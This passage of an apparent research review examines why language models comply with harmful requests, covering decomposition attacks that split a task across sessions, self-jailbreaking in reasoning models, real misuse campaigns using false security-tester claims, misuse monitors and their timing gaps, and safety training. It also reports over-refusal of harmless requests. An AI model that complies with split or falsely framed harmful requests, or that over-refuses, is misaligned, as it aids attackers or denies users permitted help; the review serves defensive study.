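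They also sorted these cases by how the model got from recognising the harm to complying. In 57 to 59% of cases across five models, the model treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. In another 37 to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless. The rest involved faulty logic, often prompted by contradictory conditions in the request.

The difference from Fu and colleagues' results probably comes mostly from the requests. A jailbreak usually contains the harmful request in its wording, even if a story or a role surrounds it, so the model has less to infer. GPT-oss-20b also had little opportunity to notice anything at the low-effort setting. At high effort, its failures were split more evenly between missing the harm and warning but still complying, though missing the harm remained more common.

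A developer who relied on figures from jailbreak studies might therefore train a model to refuse when it detects harm, even though the model doesn't detect the harm in many split requests.

### How much reasoning helps

The same reasoning settings had a large effect on GPT-oss-120b. These are its safety ratios, averaged over the three inferred forms:

| Length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
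|---|---|---|---|
| 0k tokens | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64k tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With only the pieces in front of it, the model gained 19 points when effort rose from low to medium, and almost nothing more at high effort. When the pieces were in 64k tokens of text, it gained 28 points from low to medium and another 23 from medium to high. Even so, it did worse with high effort at 64k tokens than with low effort and only the pieces.

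Low effort was also generally worse for the forms that demanded more inference. The form with an unstated bridge fact had the lowest safety ratio, and the more demanding forms improved more as effort increased. Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing an objective and recognising its harm compete for limited reasoning, so a model that uses most of its reasoning to find and connect the pieces may answer before considering whether the request is harmful.

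This could explain why extra reasoning matters less for explicit harm. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on safe answers to jailbreak prompts. Before training, attacks on openly harmful requests succeeded 63.3% of the time on average. Training on long safety reasoning lowered this to 6.7%, and short safety reasoning lowered it to 7.3%. Training on fixed refusals with no reasoning left it at 63.3%. The model needed some safety reasoning, but making it longer helped little. A request whose harm must be inferred from a long document needs more reasoning because the model has to find the harm before it can judge it.

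The benefit may also depend on the model's training. In the traces Fu and colleagues publish, GPT-oss-20b repeatedly states rules about disallowed content before it refuses. A model that hasn't learned to consult such rules could reason for just as long without checking whether the result is harmful. The effort results cover only two models from one company, so they don't show how common this benefit is.

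### How reasoning can undo a judgment

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe, even when the training contains nothing harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had learned to reason mostly from maths, science and code problems. They gave 313 openly harmful requests to each model and to the original it was trained from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60 to 95%.

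Some of these models came up with their own reasons not to refuse, though nobody had given them a false excuse for the request. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. When one user asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, the model supposed the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other models supposed the request was for fiction or research, or looked for possible benefits of complying.

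These models could generally identify the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models also answered correctly 95 to 99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether each request was safe.

Self-jailbreaking appeared in models from several developers, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The s1.1 models showed it after training on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach searched those examples for common excuses such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the models had apparently not copied the excuses from their training data.

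Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it can't explain all of them. A model might find a charitable reading even more easily when the harm must be inferred, because the final question itself is neutral. The study doesn't test this, since its requests were openly harmful.

These results are compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort helps. Yong and Bach compared models before and after reasoning training with the length of reasoning held fixed, while Fu and colleagues varied the length for a model that could already refuse in its reasoning. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice harm and to excuse it, and the model's earlier training may determine which happens more often.

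### When the reasoning counts as part of the answer

Jiang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets raised policy violations on SoSBench for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 Mini, whose visible reasoning counted as part of the answer. Larger budgets slightly lowered violations for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning the judge model could not see.

The scoring explains at least part of the difference. Let *a* be the share of final answers that violate the policy, and *u* the share of safe final answers that follow reasoning with a violation in it. For a model with hidden reasoning, the violation rate is just *a*. For a model with visible reasoning, it is

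violation rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose a larger budget lowers *a* from 12% to 10% but raises *u* from 2% to 8%, because the model writes more and sometimes works through harmful details before refusing. The measured rate then rises from about 14% to 17%, even though the final answers are safer.

Scoring a model's visible reasoning along with its answer makes sense for measuring what a user can get from the model, since harmful details are just as useful in either place. It makes less sense for measuring whether reasoning improves the model's judgment, because a model can work out that a request is dangerous, refuse it, and still receive a violation for what it wrote in its reasoning.

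Under this stricter scoring, turning reasoning on still reduced violations overall. Claude 4 Sonnet violated the policy on 23.7% of requests without reasoning and 10.6% with it, while Claude 4.1 Opus went from 17.7% to 14.5%. In chemistry, however, Opus's violations rose from 12.8% to 16.6%. Some reasoning therefore seems better than none for these models overall, although longer visible reasoning can add violations of its own.

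### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model's written reasoning doesn't include everything the model has inferred, so some researchers look instead at its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They can look for a direction along which hidden states change with some property of the prompt.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction (2024)* found a direction for refusal in models' hidden states. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, so that a model refused a request because it had classified the request as harmful.

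Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In chat models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn and cue the model's answer. They chose these positions because removing the markers made the models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those markers.

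They compared the model's mistakes with two reference groups, harmful instructions that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay closer to the harmful group at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmless group at the end of the whole prompt. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier position thus seemed to reflect whether the instruction was harmful, and the later one whether the model would refuse.

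This could also happen if the models simply changed their judgment between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues therefore intervened in the hidden states. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position:

*v* = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

They calculated a refusal direction at the later position by comparing refused and accepted instructions. In a steering test, they added a multiple of one direction to the model's hidden states:

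new state = old state + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so steering alone couldn't show that the directions meant different things.

The reply-inversion test separates them. After each instruction, Zhao and colleagues asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful instruction now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word that often begins a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

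| Instruction | Normal reply | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| An openly harmful request | Certainly | No | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction in the cake example reversed the model's stated judgment, as did subtracting it in the harmful example. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases, even though "No" meant that the harmful request was harmless. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to reply "Certainly".

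The "No" in this test is an answer to the question rather than a refusal. The refusal direction may therefore push a model towards words it uses when refusing, rather than towards a general decision to decline. Either way, its effect differs from that of the harmfulness direction. The two directions are also nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means at right angles and 1 means pointing the same way).

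These results show how a model that writes no reasoning can represent a request as harmful and still comply. For some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harmfulness signal.

### How separate are the two signals?

Work on other languages also supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. When a request is in a language the model knows less well, as when it uses an alias, the model may miss the danger or may understand it and still not refuse. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal separating harmful from harmless requests peaked at layer 9. The internal change that accompanied refusal kept growing into later layers and was nearly unrelated to that signal (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The model could therefore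 detect harm about equally well across languages but refuse unevenly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) similarly attributes failures in languages with little training data to the step from recognising harm to refusing.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) argues that a model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal are more closely connected than they look. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words, using 120 requests of each kind. The model refused every harmful request, even those without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words, although its internal harmfulness score for them was low. The paper attributes much of the apparent gap between harmfulness and refusal to such over-refusals. After separating harm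 from alarming wording, it found that refusal mainly followed harm.

This objection weakens the evidence from harmless instructions that models refused, but it doesn't explain the harmful instructions they answered or the reversed replies in Zhao and colleagues' test. Still, if refusal does depend mainly on the model's sense of harm, answering a request whose danger must be inferred would more often mean that the model hadn't recognised the harm.

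Yong and Bach found that a model's perception of harm can also change while it reasons. They measured internal directions for perceived harmfulness and compliance in 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking, where the model's own reasoning gives an excuse for complying. The sentence with the excuse lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9 on average and raised the compliance score by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both changes were close to zero. Raising the harmfulness score again after the excuse led to more refusals.

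A model that recognises harm and complies anyway may therefore have stopped judging the request as harmful by the time it answers. This makes the distinction between failing to judge and ignoring a judgment less clear than in the three explanations.

### What this means for inferred harm

Zhao and colleagues used instructions that state what the user wants, so their tests don't show what happens when the harm must be inferred. A model might then reach the end of the user's message without having combined the facts, and the harmfulness signal at that point would have no harmful conclusion to reflect. A weak harmfulness signal there would suggest that the model had failed to combine the facts or to judge the result harmful. A strong one followed by a weak refusal signal would suggest that the model had recognised the danger and was going to comply anyway. No published study seems to have measured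 both signals on requests whose harm must be inferred.

Jailbreaks can cause a model either to miss the harm or to recognise it and comply anyway. *HARC* (2026) found that some attacks suppress the harmfulness signal and others the refusal signal, both before the model writes anything. It also found that models recognise harmful content while they are writing it, even when they failed to recognise the harm in the prompt. If the same is true of inferred harm, measuring only at the end of the prompt would miss cases where the model recognises the harm only while answering.

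## What can refusal do when the pieces arrive in separate requests?

In decomposition, someone can spread the parts of a harmful task over separate conversations, so that the model never sees them together.

Suppose a school gives its pupils an assistant that helps with homework but refuses to write whole essays. A pupil opens a new chat for every paragraph and asks for a few sentences on one point. Each request looks like the tutoring the school wants, but by the end of the evening the assistant has written the essay. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write the forbidden goal as *h* and the requests as *q*₁ to *qₖ*:

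{*q*₁, …, *qₖ*} ⊨ *h*, but *qᵢ* ⊭ *h* for every *i*

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish".

The assistant has to treat the cheating pupil like everyone else who wants help with a paragraph. Let *p* be the share of such requests that it refuses. If each refusal is independent of the others, a pupil who needs *k* paragraphs meets at least one refusal with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With six paragraphs and a *p* of 1%, the chance of at least one refusal is about 6%. To raise that chance to 90%, the assistant would have to refuse 32% of all requests for help with a paragraph, including the honest ones. Better inference can't improve this trade-off, though it could help in Fu and colleagues' tests, where every piece was in the prompt.

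### Whole tasks and split tasks

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how decomposition affects agents, which are models that operate software as well as write text. They released their benchmark, DecompBench, in June 2026 and have since added newer models. The benchmark has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and cloud storage. Nearly half concern financial crime or tampering with audit records.

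Each task had to be harmful as a whole, require several dependent steps and be too hard for a weak model without safety training, but each of its parts had to look harmless by itself. To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers showed each one separately to three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. On average, the guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and a human check of 150 parts matched their labels at least 94% of the time.

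Seven agents received each task both whole and as a series of three to nine parts, averaging six. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts to imitate someone using a different account for each part.

| | Six agents, whole | Six agents, split | Qwen3-Coder-30B, whole | Qwen3-Coder-30B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

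The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the drop in refusals is not confined to old or small models. It also appeared in all eight categories of harm.

A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any one of its parts. By the formula above, an agent that refused 1% of parts would refuse about 6% of six-part tasks, and one that refused 3% of parts would refuse about 17%. These figures are close to the two ends of the observed range. The guard models also flagged about 3% of the parts as suspicious, so the agents may have refused the occasional part that looked suspicious on its own, without recognising any of the larger tasks.

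Agents complete more tasks when the tasks are split, both because they refuse less and because each part is easier to carry out than the whole. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% of the whole tasks, or about 21% of those it didn't refuse, so it would probably have completed around 21% if it had refused none. It completed 32% of the split tasks, so about 11 of the 16 percentage points it gained seem to come from easier work. The other six agents attempted too few whole tasks for the same estimate.

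Between 67.9 and 97.2% of agents' failures to complete split tasks involved no refusal, only mistakes in operating the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Such mistakes offer poor protection because developers are working to remove them.

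As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it didn't complete any either. An attacker therefore gains from access to a capable agent, and the capable agents' refusals do protect against the whole tasks. The researchers didn't test the control on split tasks, so it is unknown how far a weak model would get with the easier parts.

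In DecompBench, clearing the conversation left files, messages and database entries from earlier parts in the working environment, and later parts built on them. An agent that examined these might therefore infer more than the current request reveals. DecompBench doesn't show how much this could help, because it only compares whole tasks with split tasks whose conversation history is gone. A third condition that split the task but kept the conversation would show how many refusals return when the agent can see the earlier parts.

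### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers used decomposition before these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

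The operators' software assigned instances of Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, without giving them the wider malicious context. The operators also lied, saying that they worked for security firms and that Claude was helping to test defences.

The campaign is an impure example of decomposition because the lie gave the model a false fact to reason from, on top of the missing context. Even a model that saw the entire operation might have believed the claim, because security firms use many of the same tools with their clients' permission.

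Claude probably had some of the missing context too. According to Anthropic, it helped orchestrate the work, tracked operations over several days and wrote detailed records of what it had found. Those records correspond to the files left behind in DecompBench. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Claude refused, so we can't tell how often this evidence led it to refuse.

The group's sustained pattern of activity triggered detection. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them. By then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

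### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an engineering group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions so that none revealed it in full. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

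In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers and draft enquiries for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". The enquiries did not show the buyer's intent, but the buyer also used the same account to have Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

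Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that researchers at the security group Cisco Talos read attackers' prompt logs. The researchers found that attackers got past safeguards by splitting tasks across sessions and by claiming ownership. As in the espionage campaign, the attackers combined task splitting with false claims.

Refusals seem to have made an operator's project slower and harder without ending it in a case that OpenAI disclosed a month before the espionage campaign. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose direct requests for malicious code the model refused. The operator then asked for building blocks that had legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities it couldn't have got from public sources.

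Companies can describe only the cases they caught, so these reports can't show how often decomposition succeeds unnoticed. The reported cases may also make decomposition look easier to detect than it is, because an operator who sends thousands of requests is easier to notice than one who needs only six.

### Judging a user's requests together

The main published response is to examine a user's requests together over time, which restores the missing context. For the homework assistant, this would mean reading all of the pupil's chats from that evening. The decision is then about the user as well as the latest request, and the system can refuse a harmless-looking paragraph because of the five before it.

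Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for this approach. They assume an attacker who has a weak model that refuses nothing and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They measure what the strong model adds:

uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share completed with the weak model alone

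This is informative only for tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong one refuses. Existing tests rarely met both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of questions on hazardous knowledge without refusing. The researchers generated 4,800 new candidates and kept only about 1%, including 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. These are the shares of the 50 that an attacker got right, using up to twelve calls to the strong model for each attack:

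| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin against GPT-5, the model that refused most. Refusals pushed the scores for direct questions below chance. The weak model alone scored close to chance.

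GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so refusal stopped far more of them than it did in DecompBench. Questions about hazardous biology may keep some sign of danger in their wording even when split, whereas steps in office software look routine. Refusal is more effective against a single part when that part reveals more of the danger.

To test detection, Brown and colleagues took parts of questions that models refuse and parts of similar questions that models answer freely, and asked Llama Guard 3, a small open guard model, to tell them apart. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Even with this training, the model had trouble judging parts one at a time.

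The researchers then had the monitor judge users. A simple version reads each user's latest requests, but a long run of ordinary ones pushes the suspicious ones out of view. Their own version scores every request on arrival and stores the most suspicious. If a user has made *n* requests, it keeps

*m* = min(*n*, 30)

of them. A second model reads the stored requests together and decides whether they form a pattern of misuse. If it decides that they do, the system refuses whatever the user asks next.

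With this store, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the much larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model outperformed Llama Guard only when it had the store. A model's ability to combine facts becomes useful again once a system restores the context.

An AUC of 0.86 doesn't measure how many attackers the monitor would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The researchers found that false alarms rose significantly when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's traffic. But the test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because its harmless users also asked about hazardous biology, which few real users do.

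Companies already act against whole accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. It concluded that orchestration, meaning the coordination of many pieces of work, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration is hard to see in any single request.

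### Catching misuse in time

A monitor that detects a harmful task only after the agent has answered the last request is too late to stop the agent from helping. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues therefore measures when a monitor raises the alarm as well as whether it does. Its decomposition tests use 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations between a user and an agent, each with 3 to 13 user requests from an earlier public collection.

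The monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm when a score reaches a set threshold. The researchers define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it takes the step that achieves the goal. The aim is to

maximise P(first alarm falls in the window | harmful conversation)

subject to P(any alarm | harmless conversation) ≤ 10%

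These are the results when Gemma 4, an open model from Google, acted as the monitor. The last two columns give shares of harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Caught at any time | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for what the requests add up to | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
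| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history raised the share of conversations caught from 78% to as much as 96%. But the first alarm came within the right window at most half the time. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

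An early alarm is a less serious error than a late one, because the provider can still prevent the harm. But an early alarm can also be a lucky guess. When one of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined went off, nothing harmful had happened yet. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as well-timed raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors the researchers examined this way.

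These figures are probably better than a provider could expect with separate requests. Every test item is a single conversation, so the monitor receives the parts already joined, in order and from one user. The agent's actions also revealed much of the harm. A monitor that read only the latest message caught 78% of the conversations, which it could not have done if each step had looked innocent. One model wrote all of the agent's replies and simulated the software the agent used. The researchers also chose the best thresholds on the same data that they scored. With thresholds fixed in advance, the well-timed share fell by about 12 points on average for the Gemma monitors.

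A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a public service, where it would interrupt one harmless conversation in ten.

Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the benchmark's harmful conversations in which the agent declines at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still raised an alarm in 28 to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these alarms as errors, since the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused attempt is useful evidence for a system that judges users over time, and discarding it would help someone who keeps trying.

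### Several accounts and several providers

Considering separate requests together works best when the user has no reason to avoid it, as with the user who wants the satay recipe. Someone who splits a task on purpose can send some of the pieces from another account.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a stable way to identify each user. They argue that changing accounts takes money and effort, particularly if a provider checks payment details or identity, and that the switching itself may look unusual. The espionage campaign partly supports this argument, since Anthropic found and banned the accounts involved.

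Another case shows how little this cost deters a well-funded organisation. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, sent from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. The alleged purpose was to train another model on Claude's answers, which is not decomposition. Anthropic linked these accounts, but they produced up to 3 million exchanges a day, and six accounts that each sent one ordinary request would leave far less evidence connecting them.

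Several people can also share one account. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, a reseller used one account to relay tens of thousands of messages within days between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their requests were mixed with the rightful owner's. A monitor that combines all the requests under such an account may detect a pattern that no single customer intended, or miss a real one among other people's requests.

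Even a provider that could identify every user would see only the requests sent to its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. If someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider receives a record of the requests.

One service in the September report gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for this routing, because the operator presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service and told the other companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

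Companies could in principle combine their records before an attack is complete, but they would have to share far more about ordinary users than they do when they exchange findings about a known attacker.

### Privacy and cost

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and caution against using their results to justify controlling real traffic. Brown and colleagues propose storing up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. For an innocent user, these may well be the most private ones, such as questions about an illness or a crime they suffered.

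Some customers pay for services that retain no data, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. The provider then can't link their requests later because it hasn't kept them. The service for life scientists used such an arrangement to hide the content of its requests.

Computing costs depend on how much the monitor rereads. A monitor that goes through a user's whole history at each new request reads

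1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

requests in total, which is about 80,000 for a user who makes 400. A store of 30 reduces this to about 12,000, including one reading of each request to score it. Brown and colleagues consider their method relatively inexpensive for this reason. People who investigate the alarms are probably a bigger expense, and the espionage investigation took ten days even though Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data.

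### Knowing who is asking

Providers can also supply the missing fact by establishing who the user is before giving access. After reviewing several cases of biological research with both medical and military uses, Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

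The model can decide whether to answer based on what the provider knows about the user as well as on the request, so it can answer a technical question from one laboratory and refuse the same question from elsewhere. This avoids having to infer the user's purpose from scattered requests, and it works even when the user sends only one.

Knowing who users are doesn't establish what they intend, though. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. It also points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own programme, as was true of thousands of people in the Soviet biological weapons programme. In such a case, the institution itself divides the task, and a truthful user would pass every check.

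## How can models be trained to refuse harm they have to infer?

Training can help only if the model has the facts it needs to infer the harm, as when a user mentions the adrenaline pen and asks for the satay recipe in the same conversation. Researchers have published many methods for making models refuse more reliably, but have tested most of them on openly harmful requests and jailbreaks. A method can do well on such tests by making a model refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, which doesn't help when the model hasn't recognised the harm.

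### Reasoning about safety before answering

In ordinary refusal training, a model learns the rules indirectly, from many requests paired with approved answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly, which the company used for o1 and the reasoning models that followed.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each training request, it put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had a model write its reasoning and an answer. Another model, given the rules, scored the results, and OpenAI discarded the poor ones. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI improved the reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from their scores.

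Training a model to reason in writing before it answers seems well suited to inferred harm, because it lets the model combine facts before deciding. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for help avoiding the police and writes the request in a simple cipher. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. But this takes only one step of inference, since the decoded text states the harm openly. In its main results, OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, but they don't show whether o1 would notice a danger it had to infer from several facts.

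Later researchers copied the method with public data, usually by training a small model on a larger one's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that the small models kept some of their earlier behavior. A model that gave an unsafe answer often answered the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers also left the model in an internal state closer to its state before safety training.

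They used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal state differed most from the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three public test sets of jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, but scores on maths and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%. Old habits might matter even more for inferred harm, because the wording of the request is less likely to trigger reasoning about safety.

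The content of the training examples matters too. Zhang and colleagues, who also compared long and short safety reasoning, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's safe answers unchanged, which lowered the success rate of one strong jailbreak method only from 66% to 54%. They traced much of the problem to examples where the reasoning rejects the harmful core of a request but is unsure about its harmless-looking framing, such as a role the user wants the model to play. An automatic safety filter removed other examples but kept these, so their share of the data doubled from 33% to 66%. Removing them along with the other risky examples cut average attack success from 45% to 21%.

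They then told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests at once, without considering other ways to fulfil them. Across four models, training on the new examples cut the jailbreak's success rate to 13%, compared with 63% after plain copying. The instruction to refuse at once suits jailbreaks, where the wording usually contains the harmful request. It suits the satay request less well, because the model has to connect several facts before it can judge the request, and the best answer is another way to make the lunch.

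*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It trains models to follow a set structure in which they assess an instruction's harmfulness before answering. Its failure cases include harmful intent behind innocuous phrases and harmless requests refused for containing a word such as "kill". Assessing harmfulness first doesn't ensure that the model bases its answer on the right facts.

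Some methods train the missing inference more directly. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model to work out the user's underlying intent before it responds. No attack in its tests succeeded more than half the time, and the model refused fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) trains a model on about 4,000 examples of reasoning about an answer's consequences, including some for harmless prompts that sound sensitive. This fits the satay request better because the user has no bad intent to discover, but the paper's results are also about jailbreaks and over-refusal.

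*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training on generic safe behaviour may leave a model relying on superficial patterns, and tries to teach the model what makes something unsafe. This is a sensible aim for inferred harm, but a model can know what is unsafe and still fail to apply that knowledge when it has to piece the facts together.

Recent tests suggest that reasoning makes agents less likely to carry out harm they have to infer, but doesn't stop them entirely. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents computer tasks whose harm they could discover only by combining what appeared on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models tested carried out the harmful action in 71 to 92% of cases without reasoning and in 18 to 52% with it. They completed at least 92% of the matched harmless tasks, so neither incompetence nor general caution explains the results. A group of proprietary models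 rarely carried out the harmful action, but also left many of the harmless tasks unfinished.

### SafePATH and STAR-1 on inferred harm

Fu and colleagues ran what seems to be the only published test of safety training on harm that a model must infer from several pieces of information. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with two versions given extra safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1.

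The simpler method, *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), trains models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about four minutes, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests, fell from 49% to 10%.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 training examples modelled on deliberative alignment. The researchers collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, then gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the relevant policy and had it reason about the instruction. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. From the 2,368 examples that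 got full marks on all three, the researchers selected 1,000, keeping a mix of categories and sources. Training on these examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average share of safe answers on four standard safety tests from 45.4% to 93.3%.

The same model did much less well on Fu and colleagues' split requests:

| Safety ratio | Original model | With SafePATH | With STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
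| Stated outright | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two pieces | 29.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Three-piece chain | 26.3% | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Four pieces with an unstated bridge fact | 47.5% | 85.0% | 57.0% |
| Average of the three inferred forms | 34.2% | 82.3% | 55.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.6% | 41.2% | 36.4% |

XSTest is a public set of requests that sound dangerous. The over-refusal figures come from its harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

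STAR-1 and SafePATH both helped with inferred harm, but STAR-1 helped more with stated harm. It raised the safety ratio by 28 points when the harm was stated and by 21 when it had to be inferred, so the gap between the two kinds of request grew from 38 points to 45. SafePATH reduced the gap to 18 points.

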